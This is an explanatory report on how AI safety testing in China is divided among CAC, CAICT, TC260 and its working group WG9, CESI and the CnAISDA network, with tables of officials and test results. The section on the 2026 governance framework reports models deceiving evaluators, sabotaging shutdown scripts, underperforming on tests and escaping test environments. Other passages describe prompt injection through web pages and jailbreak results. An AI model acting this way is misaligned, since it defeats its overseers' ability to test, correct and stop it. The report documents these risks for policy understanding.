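# Who leads AI safety testing in China

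## How AI safety testing is divided in China, and how to tell who is in charge

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model produces harmful output, helps people do harm or acts against its instructions. In late 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government institute to run such tests on the most advanced models, and several other countries followed. In China, the work is divided among an internet regulator, an industry ministry, the security services, a standards committee and various state-backed laboratories, universities and companies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China among the foreign institutes, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models, and it announced no director when it launched in February 2025. No single person can therefore be named as the head of China's AI safety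 institute, and a reader has to ask who heads a particular part of the work.

The word "safety" adds to the confusion because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that *anquan* is also part of the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". A single *anquan* test programme can cover political content, hacking and the model's own behaviour. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) gives the example of FlagEval, a test platform from the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), whose safety category includes output "harmful to the national image" as well as help with cyberattacks and leaks of private data.

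The British and American institutes concentrate on frontier risks, which are severe risks from the most capable models, such as deception, loss of human control, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. A Chinese body can do a great deal of *anquan* testing but very little testing for these risks.

### Who can stop a model

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and main censor, has the most power over AI safety testing. Rules from July 2023 require developers to file public chatbots and image generators with the government. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, describes the process. The developer tests its model with a bank of questions on the risks in a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It also gives the cyberspace authorities access to the model before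 release so they can test it themselves. Both the provincial and national authorities must approve the model. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had completed the process, 238 of them that year. Concordia's account relies on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, so the details are less certain than the main steps.

Concordia likens the process to licensing, but for a fairly narrow set of domestic concerns, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. Zhuang Rongwen has led CAC since 2018, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a June briefing on the planned US-China talks about AI safety. He also directs the general office of the party commission above CAC and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, roles that fit this domestic focus. Still, Elmgren and Guest conclude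 that if China ever blocked a model over safety, CAC would probably do it.

CAC did not hurry to add more binding law after the 2023 rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that CAC kept its influence through TC260 and updates to the committee's risk framework.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), invites companies to register for rounds of safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covered the most recent round in March. Companies have a commercial reason to sign up because a good score reassures customers, but CAICT cannot block a model's release. The state is becoming more interested in such testing. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model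 risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security through its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, and the Ministry of State Security covers intelligence and threats to the state. Both have strong cyber expertise and are clearly interested in AI risks, but neither is primarily a tester of AI models. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

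In early 2026, responsibility for the safety of OpenClaw, a software agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, was split among at least four Chinese offices. The agent had spread very quickly in China, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* traces the official response. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database carried a warning about security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published guidance on misinformation, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted a practice guide, and an industry alliance managed by CAICT began testing cloud providers.

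### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society briefing calls the underlying problem the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing models lack the power to act on what they find, while the agencies that could act don't have the specialised skill to test frontier models. The briefing finds this gap in both Washington and Beijing. In China, it counts eight ministries, commissions and armed services with a stake in the subject, none of them clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

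China's technical institutes do not appear to have the links to biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists, or to the police, that would let them test models under classified conditions. Chinese testers also have not worked as closely with the leading AI companies as staff of the American government's testing centre have. The chains of command above CAC and MIIT are separate up to a senior level. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the commission above CAC, while Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing manages the industrial portfolio that includes MIIT.

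That argument is slightly too broad. CAC examines models before release and can refuse them, which no American agency could do when the briefing appeared. The gap is real for frontier risks. A laboratory can find that a model gives useful help with a weapon and publish the result, but it cannot keep the model off the market. CAC can, but its question bank, as Concordia described it, was written for other purposes. The briefing is also about whom American negotiators should talk to, and a missing counterpart is a bigger problem for them than it might be for a Chinese company trying to get a product approved.

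The gap may be narrowing. China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, according to the headline of a 10 September 2026 brief in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Four days later, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic had warned about. But flagging a risk is easier than testing for it. The development to watch for is the addition of a frontier test to the compulsory filing, which would combine testing expertise with regulatory power.

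### CnAISDA, the institute that does not test

CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It has eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories
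- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both think tanks under MIIT

DigiChina noticed that the list omits the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), whose name sounds most like that of a safety institute. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits Beijing-AISI's director, Zeng Yi, with helping to build the network. The study draws on dozens of interviews and is the fullest account of the network.

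CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number and where its three best-known figures are based. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises the State Council, introduced the network in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, championed the network publicly and wrote a newspaper article about its launch, but CnAISDA's website did not mention her. The site named ten experts without stating their roles.

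CnAISDA does no testing partly because it lacks resources. Singer and colleagues saw no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. Three of CnAISDA's members (CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI) already ran their own evaluations. Several groups had tried during 2024 to become the national institute, and creating a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them. Singer and colleagues also think the leadership wanted to join international discussions without imposing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers while growth was the priority. This is an inference about motive, but it fits what CnAISDA has done since. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious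 About AI Safety?* noted that companies' voluntary safety commitments also reappeared there under CnAISDA's name, with DeepSeek missing from the second round. In June 2026 the Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that does no testing.

CnAISDA's standing with the government is less clear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but in spring 2025 Concordia was still waiting for an official to endorse it in public. Singer and colleagues suggest that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, may have sponsored CnAISDA.

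### Two outside maps of the field

Most of what English-language readers know about the division of labour comes from two surveys, both now about two years old.

Concordia AI published an analysis of China's evaluations in September 2024, supported by a database it maintained. Its review of that year counted over 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutions that had published tests or benchmarks for frontier risks. It also found that the number of research groups working regularly on frontier safety rose from 11 to 24 between May and December, mostly through university laboratories. This gives some support to the idea that skill is growing most in the institutions furthest from the regulators. These counts don't measure the quality of the tests, and Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of some of them unclear.

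The figure of 40 dates from 2024 and should be cited with that year, because much has changed since. CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety (WG9) in March. Concordia released a new edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report, with an interactive website, on 14 July 2026.

The other map comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, which published Elmgren and Guest's list in October 2024. They reviewed English-language work on Chinese AI governance, searched in Mandarin on Google and Sogou, and then searched Chinese government documents. To get on the list, an institution had to do at least one of the things the British and American institutes do (technical research including evaluations, standards, or cooperation) and have close ties to the government. That rule leaves out most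 universities and companies. The five most promising counterparts were:

| Institution | What to approach it about |
|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation |
| TC260 | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | International cooperation |
| BAAI | International cooperation |

Elmgren and Guest left CAC off their list of five because they considered its censorship role a reason to avoid it. The list therefore shows whom a foreign institute might want to work with, but it is a poor guide to who holds power. Since August 2025, the web version of IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* has carried a note that CnAISDA now exists.

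The two maps are not fully independent. Elmgren and Guest used Concordia's publications as a starting point, among others, and later co-wrote the main study of CnAISDA. Concordia also works with organizations it describes. It wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025, and collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT in 2024. These collaborations probably make Concordia better informed, but they are also a reason to look for a second source when it praises Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT.

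### How to find out who leads a body

Reports often use "the head" of a Chinese testing body to refer to any of three different people. The following steps identify which one in most cases.

1. Decide which kind of leader the question is about. The administrative head runs the institution and answers to whoever funds it. The technical lead designs the tests, and the place to look for that name is the test report itself. A committee chair steers people who work for other organisations and cannot give them orders. One person may fill two of these roles: Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab and also chairs WG9, whose vice-chairs come from four other bodies.
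2. Find a dated official notice, such as an appointment, a committee announcement or a meeting record, and match the institution's name in Chinese. English names are treacherous here. An earlier website used CnAISDA's exact Chinese name with a different English one, and Zeng Yi had announced a separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024.
3. Look for a newer source that shows the person still in the post. Without one, give the date of the last confirmation and leave it at that.

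The last step catches more errors than one might expect. The Asia Society wrote in June 2026 that Zeng serves on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and that Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. A year earlier, Singer and colleagues had described both roles in the past tense. Xue may still be chair, but it would take an official notice to confirm this.

The table applies the same check to the main figures in this section.

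| Person | Post | Latest dated confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang Rongwen | Head of CAC | Asia Society, June 2026 |
| Chen Yixin | Minister of State Security | China Daily, September 2026 |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | Asia Society, June 2026 |
| Fu Ying | Honorary dean of the same institute | Asia Society, June 2026 |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Singer and colleagues, June 2025; unconfirmed for 2026 |
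| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI | Singer and colleagues, June 2025; unconfirmed for 2026 |

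## Who writes the AI safety standards: TC260 and CESI

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is China's main standard-setter for AI safety. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, and over 80 more were in progress. One of its documents lists the risks that developers test for in the CAC filing.

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but CAC steers it. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, was TC260's chairman on 31 March 2026, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). SESEC, an EU-funded project that keeps a European standards expert in China, attended many of the sessions, so it is probably the best English-language source on the committee's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes TC260 as an organisation under CAC.

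TC260's secretariat does the everyday work, such as issuing drafts for comment. SESEC reported in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) that the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under MIIT, runs the secretariat. This still lacks confirmation from an official Chinese page. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to securing AI applications that the secretariat issued in January, lists CESI first among its drafting organisations, which fits SESEC's account but doesn't prove it. If SESEC is right, TC260 has a chairman from the internet regulator and a secretariat run by an institute under the industry ministry.

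### Who runs WG9

TC260 announced WG9, its AI safety working group, on 20 March 2026. Until then, the Special Working Group for Emerging Technology Security did most of this work. That group, which still exists, also handled subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's job is to survey existing AI safety standards, propose a system for organising them and write new ones. Concordia AI lists WG9's leaders as follows, based on the March announcement.

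| Person | Role in WG9 | Home institution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Bowen | Chair | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Zhang Zhen | Vice-chair | CNCERT |
| Wei Kai | Vice-chair | CAICT |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Vice-chair | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | Vice-chair | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center |

CNCERT is under CAC and CAICT is under MIIT, so the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the police all have someone in the group's leadership. The vice-chairs come from state bodies that already do their own work in security or testing, so WG9 can't easily write a standard that conflicts with a ministry's existing programme without that ministry noticing. Universities and companies have no one in the leadership. Zhou is the only leader whose institution is primarily a research laboratory, and much of the pressure for frontier testing will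 probably have to come from him. Wei Kai may help, since CAICT's benchmark now covers frontier risks. Zhou's position is a little awkward because his laboratory builds the kind of models the standards are meant to cover.

Companies can influence the standards by joining the committee. Any company, university or research institute can apply if it is registered in China, works in the field and accepts the committee's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). WG9 had 89 member organisations by its first meeting, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Members can also lead the drafting of a standard, as the state-owned telephone company China Mobile is doing for one on AI agents.

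### How a standard gets from proposal to use

Chinese national standards can be mandatory (GB), voluntary (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z). TC260's secretariat can also issue a practice guide, which is quicker and may lead to a standard. In March 2026, for example, the secretariat issued a practice guide for testing home security cameras, after CAC published draft rules for a cybersecurity label in November 2025. Within weeks of the guide, a TC260 working group was discussing a national standard on the same subject.

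AI standards now start in WG9. A regulator or member proposes a project, the group discusses it and drafts the standard, and TC260 releases the draft for public comment before it goes for approval. At the first meeting, on 31 March in the southern city of Zhuhai, members took up eight new proposals, five standards already under development and the translation of two standards into foreign languages.

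At the meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore mutual recognition of test results, under which a regulator would accept a test done abroad instead of requiring a new one. Testers would first have to agree on what to measure and how, so translating the standards is a modest practical start. That week, TC260 also set up a study group on international cybersecurity standards. Lin Ning, a CESI researcher, chairs the group, whose work includes comparing Chinese standards with foreign ones and helping China propose its own.

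On 4 April, TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading AI applications by security risk
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- "anthropomorphic" services, which imitate human personality or companionship
- AI agents
- guardrails, the controls that keep a model from harmful output
- data security and personal information

None of these is a standard for testing whether a model can help with a weapon or deceive its developers. Work on agents could cover some loss-of-control problems, but the list is mostly about products people already use. Zhou's remarks therefore reflect what he wants more than what WG9 will write first.

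The grading standard shows how long even a high-priority project takes. In September 2025, TC260 set out five levels of AI risk and then looked for experts to help turn them into a standard for particular applications. WG9 had a draft for comment on its agenda in March 2026, but SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) still listed the project as "under drafting", perhaps because the comments at that stage came from within the group. The finished standard will be voluntary.

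Two other WG9 projects would produce mandatory standards, and CAC has clearly influenced both. CAC published draft rules on anthropomorphic services in December 2025, and a mandatory standard was meant to be developed alongside them. WG9 members argued over excessive reliance on AI, the protection of children and how users could delete what a service stores about them. CAC issued the final rules in April 2026, so the draft standard now needs substantial revision to match. WG9's leaders expect it to be approved for publication in April 2027.

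China Mobile is drafting the other mandatory standard, on agents, which CAC itself proposed. It would cover agents on phones, computers and wearable devices as well as in the cloud. Developers and operators would have to control an agent's permissions, keep logs, involve a human in high-risk operations and provide an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and the technology too immature for binding rules. They have a point about the definition, because a tester can't check compliance without knowing which products the standard covers. But a voluntary standard would let each company decide whether to provide an emergency shutdown.

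WG9 grew quickly after its first meeting. Its second plenary, in Shanghai on 12–13 May, drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A third followed on 18 July at Shanghai AI Lab, where members discussed national standards and security rules for the use of AI in various industries. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that standards in six areas were about to be released for public comment. The publisher is a news-digest account on the Chinese portal Sina, so the report needs checking against TC260's own notices. It is unconfirmed whether the standards in all six areas have been released.

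In January 2025, TC260 published the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, a blueprint of the AI safety standards it intended to write. At the time, it was developing one mandatory standard, six voluntary ones and an implementation guideline, according to SESEC. The blueprint was meant to put the 2024 edition of TC260's risk framework into practice. By spring 2026, a second edition of the framework had come out, but TC260 had not updated the blueprint. Concordia expected a revision to be among WG9's first tasks. A revised blueprint would be the clearest sign of whether frontier tests are coming.

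### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The framework is TC260's general account of AI risks and how to address them. The committee has published an edition each September since 2024. The editions are not binding, but each has given testers a better idea of what later standards might require.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of promoting consensus. It covered risks inherent in the technology and from its use. Concordia noted at the time, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, that the framework covered frontier risks substantially. For testers, it was mainly a shared list of problems. It raised the idea of grading AI systems but did not yet grade the risks.

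TC260 and CNCERT added that step in Version 2.0, released in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. This gives a tester grounds for examining a hospital system more strictly than a writing aid. Version 2.0 also covers wider social effects, such as those on employment. Carnegie read the new version as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulation, and the grading project in WG9 supports that reading.

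Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. CAC guided the work, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website. The notice names two drafting bodies, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own Data and Technology Support Center. It also mentions unnamed research institutes and companies, so CESI may have taken part, but the framework looks much more like CAC's project than CESI's.

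TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most useful edition for testers. It lists risks including models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. Testers therefore have to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and secure the test environment against the model itself.

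TC260 also notes that outsiders find it hard to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that users can remove safety mechanisms from open models. A new appendix describes a way to manage risks from agents.

Li Yangchun, one of the people involved and a deputy institute director at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, wants companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to carry out spot checks, with tests that change as the technology does. Li described this system in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website. The CAC filing already combines company tests with official checks, so regular third-party verification would be the bigger change. It would also bring more work to China's test centres.

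In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's Data and Technology Support Center, said that China still needs routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. This admission from within CAC suggests that the framework is more developed than the tests.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores one of its requirements may later face the same requirement in a mandatory standard.

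### CESI: who leads it and what it tests

CESI is also called MIIT's 4th Electronics Research Institute, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), translated by CSET, an American research centre. CESI's president and the heads of its AI and information security work cannot be confirmed for 2026, but several other senior people can be, mostly from SESEC's records of meetings they attended.

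| Person or post | Position | Latest dated confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Kefeng | Vice president of CESI | SESEC, June 2026 |
| Guo Nan | Vice president of CESI | SESEC, March 2026 |
| Dong Jian | Director of CESI's Information Technology Research Center | SESEC, June 2026 |
| Liu Xiangang | CESI; secretary-general of the IT standards committee TC28 | SESEC, June 2026 |
| President of CESI | Not confirmed | None |
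| Head of AI work | Not confirmed | None |
| Head of information security work | Not confirmed | None |

The January practice guide gives a clue about who holds the last of these posts. The first two drafters it names are Yao Xiangzhen and Hao Chunliang, and the first organisation it names is CESI. They may well work at CESI, but the guide does not give anyone's employer or job title.

CESI's influence extends beyond TC260. It supplies the secretary-general of TC28, the national committee for information technology standards (SESEC, *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization*, 2026). Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of MIIT, chairs TC28. CESI also runs the secretariat of TC28's AI subcommittee, whose work includes risk management and trustworthiness (SESEC, 2026).

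The two committees' work overlaps on agents. WG9 is writing security requirements for them, and SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes TC28's work on how agents connect to one another and how to evaluate their abilities and grade them. A company that builds agents may therefore have to follow standards from two committees, one under a CAC official and the other under an MIIT official. CESI works for both committees, so it is well placed to keep their standards consistent.

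CESI has announced pilot assessments against a voluntary standard in the software, internet, finance and defence industries, according to SESEC. These appear to measure organisations' capabilities rather than test whether a model gives dangerous answers. It is unconfirmed whether CESI tests or certifies AI models for safety. SESEC expects state-linked and large private companies in China to start asking their suppliers for assessments against the standard, which could in practice make it a condition of doing business with them.

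## Who runs the state's tests: CAICT and the other government centres

CAICT runs the best-known government tests of AI models in China. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, left in September 2026 for MIIT, the ministry that oversees CAICT. He was still CAICT's president on 24 July, when National Business Daily reported his speech at an Asia-Pacific meeting in Chengdu. On 20 September the State Council appointed him a vice minister, according to Xinhua, and a biography on China National Radio's website lists the CAICT presidency among his former posts. It is unconfirmed who his successor is and whether his duties at the ministry include AI or CAICT.

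Three people below CAICT's president matter for AI testing. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, spoke about the limits of testing in an October speech covered by the news portal ifeng. Wei Kai directs CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to a September report by the financial news outlet Yicai. Wu Tongning, the institute's deputy director, talked to Qilu Evening News in October about China's work on AI standards.

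| Post | Person | Latest dated confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| President of CAICT | Not confirmed since Yu Xiaohui left | Yu last in post: National Business Daily, July 2026 |
| Vice-president of CAICT | Ao Li | ifeng, October 2026 |
| Director, Artificial Intelligence Research Institute | Wei Kai | Yicai, September 2026 |
| Deputy director of the same institute | Wu Tongning | Qilu Evening News, October 2026 |
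| Day-to-day head of the AI Safety Benchmark | Not confirmed | None |

A company or foreign researcher would most want the last row filled. Wei is probably the right person to ask, as the head of the AI institute and CAICT's vice-chair in WG9. That is a guess from Wei's job title, and someone more junior may well do the daily work.

### How a test round works

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and has usually published results every quarter. The 2026 call for entries shows how a round runs. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, described the call in his newsletter, ChinAI, one of the few English-language sources that follow the benchmark.

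1. CAICT announces the round, lists the kinds of product it will test and invites companies to register.
2. AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT manages, helps to bring companies in. CAICT needs this help because nobody has to take part.
3. CAICT runs the tests, in June and July for the 2026 round.
4. CAICT issues certificates.
5. CAICT publishes the results, mostly with the names removed.

It is unconfirmed whether CAICT has published the results of the June–July round.

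The certificates are for a company's customers, while the results published for the public show how a group of models did without naming the companies that did badly. CAICT probably couldn't recruit as many companies if it named the worst performers. People choosing between products can therefore see that some models are risky, but usually can't tell which ones to avoid.

A certificate's meaning also depends on what CAICT tested. The 2026 call had five categories, and Ding gave an example from each:

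- the safety of models themselves, such as coding models
- the platforms that companies use to develop large models
- applications, such as AI smartphones
- the use of AI for safety and security work, including automated tests involving agents
- infrastructure, including a measure of how much coding an AI system does on its own

The last example seems to measure ability more than safety, so the meaning of "passed CAICT's safety evaluation" depends on which category the product entered.

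They should also ask which version CAICT tested. In the October speech, given at a forum session on insurance, Ao, a vice-president of the institute, said that a model's behaviour drifts quickly from one version to the next, so a single assessment can't establish its long-term performance or safety. A CAICT certificate from July describes the July model, which the developer may have changed several times by December.

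Ao's answer is to keep watching a product after the first test, and to have an insurer watch it too. CAICT has an arrangement with two Chinese insurers, PICC Property and Casualty and China Re Property and Casualty. It breaks each risk down into what would trigger it, how often it would happen and how much harm it would do, which an insurer needs to know. Since September, CAICT and PICC have taken one company's "digital employee", an AI agent, from risk assessment to applying for liability cover. They have also set up procedures to monitor a product during the policy and to find the cause when something goes wrong.

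Ao was promoting a CAICT service, so some enthusiasm is to be expected, and one product is a very small start. Ao also said that general benchmarks and scattered data don't give insurers enough information to set a price, so the scheme still lacks much of what it needs. But insurers could give companies a financial reason to have each new version tested, which CAICT cannot order them to do.

AIIA also asks companies to sign safety commitments. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed its commitments for AI agents, according to Concordia AI. AIIA is well placed to check such commitments because it also helps with the tests, but it is unconfirmed whether it has ever compared a company's test results with its commitments.

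### What the tests found

The fullest published results come from a test of 15 open-source coding models. Nine belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, four to Zhipu's GLM family and two to DeepSeek. CAICT issued the ratings in July 2025 and published the full results that November. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT used three kinds of task to test for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

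| Task | What the model does | What CAICT found |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | Writes a program from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code-to-code | Rewrites an existing program | Models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7% of the time |
| Code-to-text | Explains a program in words | Models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower |

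Models also refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. The text-to-code result is the most worrying of these because a model that gives beginners working attack code about a third of the time adds to the number of possible attackers. Skilled attackers can write malware anyway. But the percentages depend on which requests CAICT chose, and working attack code may still fail against a defended system. The models are also old by now. The test is therefore better evidence of what CAICT can measure than of how risky current Chinese models are.

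CAICT's finding that 11 of the 15 models posed a medium or high risk can be only partly traced to individual developers. CAICT named the three developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Only four models did better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine posed a medium or high risk. No similar conclusion is possible for DeepSeek or Zhipu, because all or none of either developer's models could have been among the four.

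Identifying who was responsible inside CAICT is harder. Yu was president when the full results came out, so he carried the administrative responsibility. Wei's post is confirmed for September 2026, which doesn't prove that Wei oversaw a test in July 2025. The test's designer is unconfirmed. Even an author list might not show who at CAICT was responsible, because someone who signs a CAICT report may work for another organisation. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* discusses a 2025 CAICT report whose four authors had ties to CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

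That report also gives the results of CAICT's hallucination tests, in which all 15 models made false statements more than 10% of the time. The rates varied widely, but no developer in the group had solved the problem. A hallucination rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so an ordinary user can't infer from these results how often a chatbot will be wrong.

CAICT did name the model in a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology company. It was the largest version of DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 6% of cases those steps touched on sensitive categories, and CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer would miss such material. But in China "sensitive" can cover both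 dangerous instructions and politically unwelcome remarks, and the 6% figure doesn't separate them.

CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output. This finding is harder to use because CAICT left out the starting rate and the model's name. The rate tripled, but that could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and nobody outside can repeat the test without knowing which model was used.

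### Did the benchmark shrink?

The first version of the benchmark, in April 2024, was fairly broad. Its test topics included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to the loss-of-control risks that the British and American institutes study. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media. It used attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The next update, published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucinations.

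*Abandoned?*, a 2025 issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. Only CAICT's still got regular updates. The public pages of the other two hadn't changed in well over a year. But Ding thought the scope of CAICT's updates was shrinking compared with the first version.

In March 2026, Ding withdrew the criticism, writing that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk. He had missed the detailed assessments of coding models.

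Ding's 2026 correction probably goes too far, and the 2025 argument is stronger on this point. Testing whether a coding model will write malware is serious work, and Ding was right to credit CAICT for it. But hallucinations and coding are only two subjects, and neither replaces the 2024 questions about power-seeking. Concordia reviewed the same record after Ding's correction and still concluded that the results published during 2025 were narrower than the original framework.

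CAICT gave some explanation for its priorities in a November 2025 report, where it proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. This method ranked loss of control and AI self-awareness as a "medium-low priority" because CAICT thought they were unlikely in the near term, though the harm would be very severe. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they were likely, even though the harm was smaller.

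The method is reasonable for deciding what to fix this year but works less well for deciding what to test, because an institute needs tests to find out whether an unlikely risk has become likely. CAICT partly accepted this and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia because Yu had spoken publicly about their importance.

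### What Benchmark 2.0 added

Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The original benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. Version 2.0 keeps those parts and adds three more:

- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
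- the safety of agents and of the platforms they run on

On paper, this brings CAICT much closer to the British and American institutes. "Misuse in dangerous fields" may also cover weapons, a gap in the November report.

CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. A phone assistant might, for instance, decline to write an insult but still carry out an instruction that harms its owner, and a test that examined only its words would give it a good score. Ao said in October that the risk was moving from AI that says the wrong thing to AI that does the wrong thing.

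| Part of Benchmark 2.0 | Tests since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety | None confirmed |
| Energy, finance, transport and other settings | None confirmed |
| Agents and agent platforms | Results on agents that run on users' devices; AIIA has also begun testing cloud providers that host OpenClaw |
| The original parts | Coding models and AI smartphones were in the June–July round; results unconfirmed |

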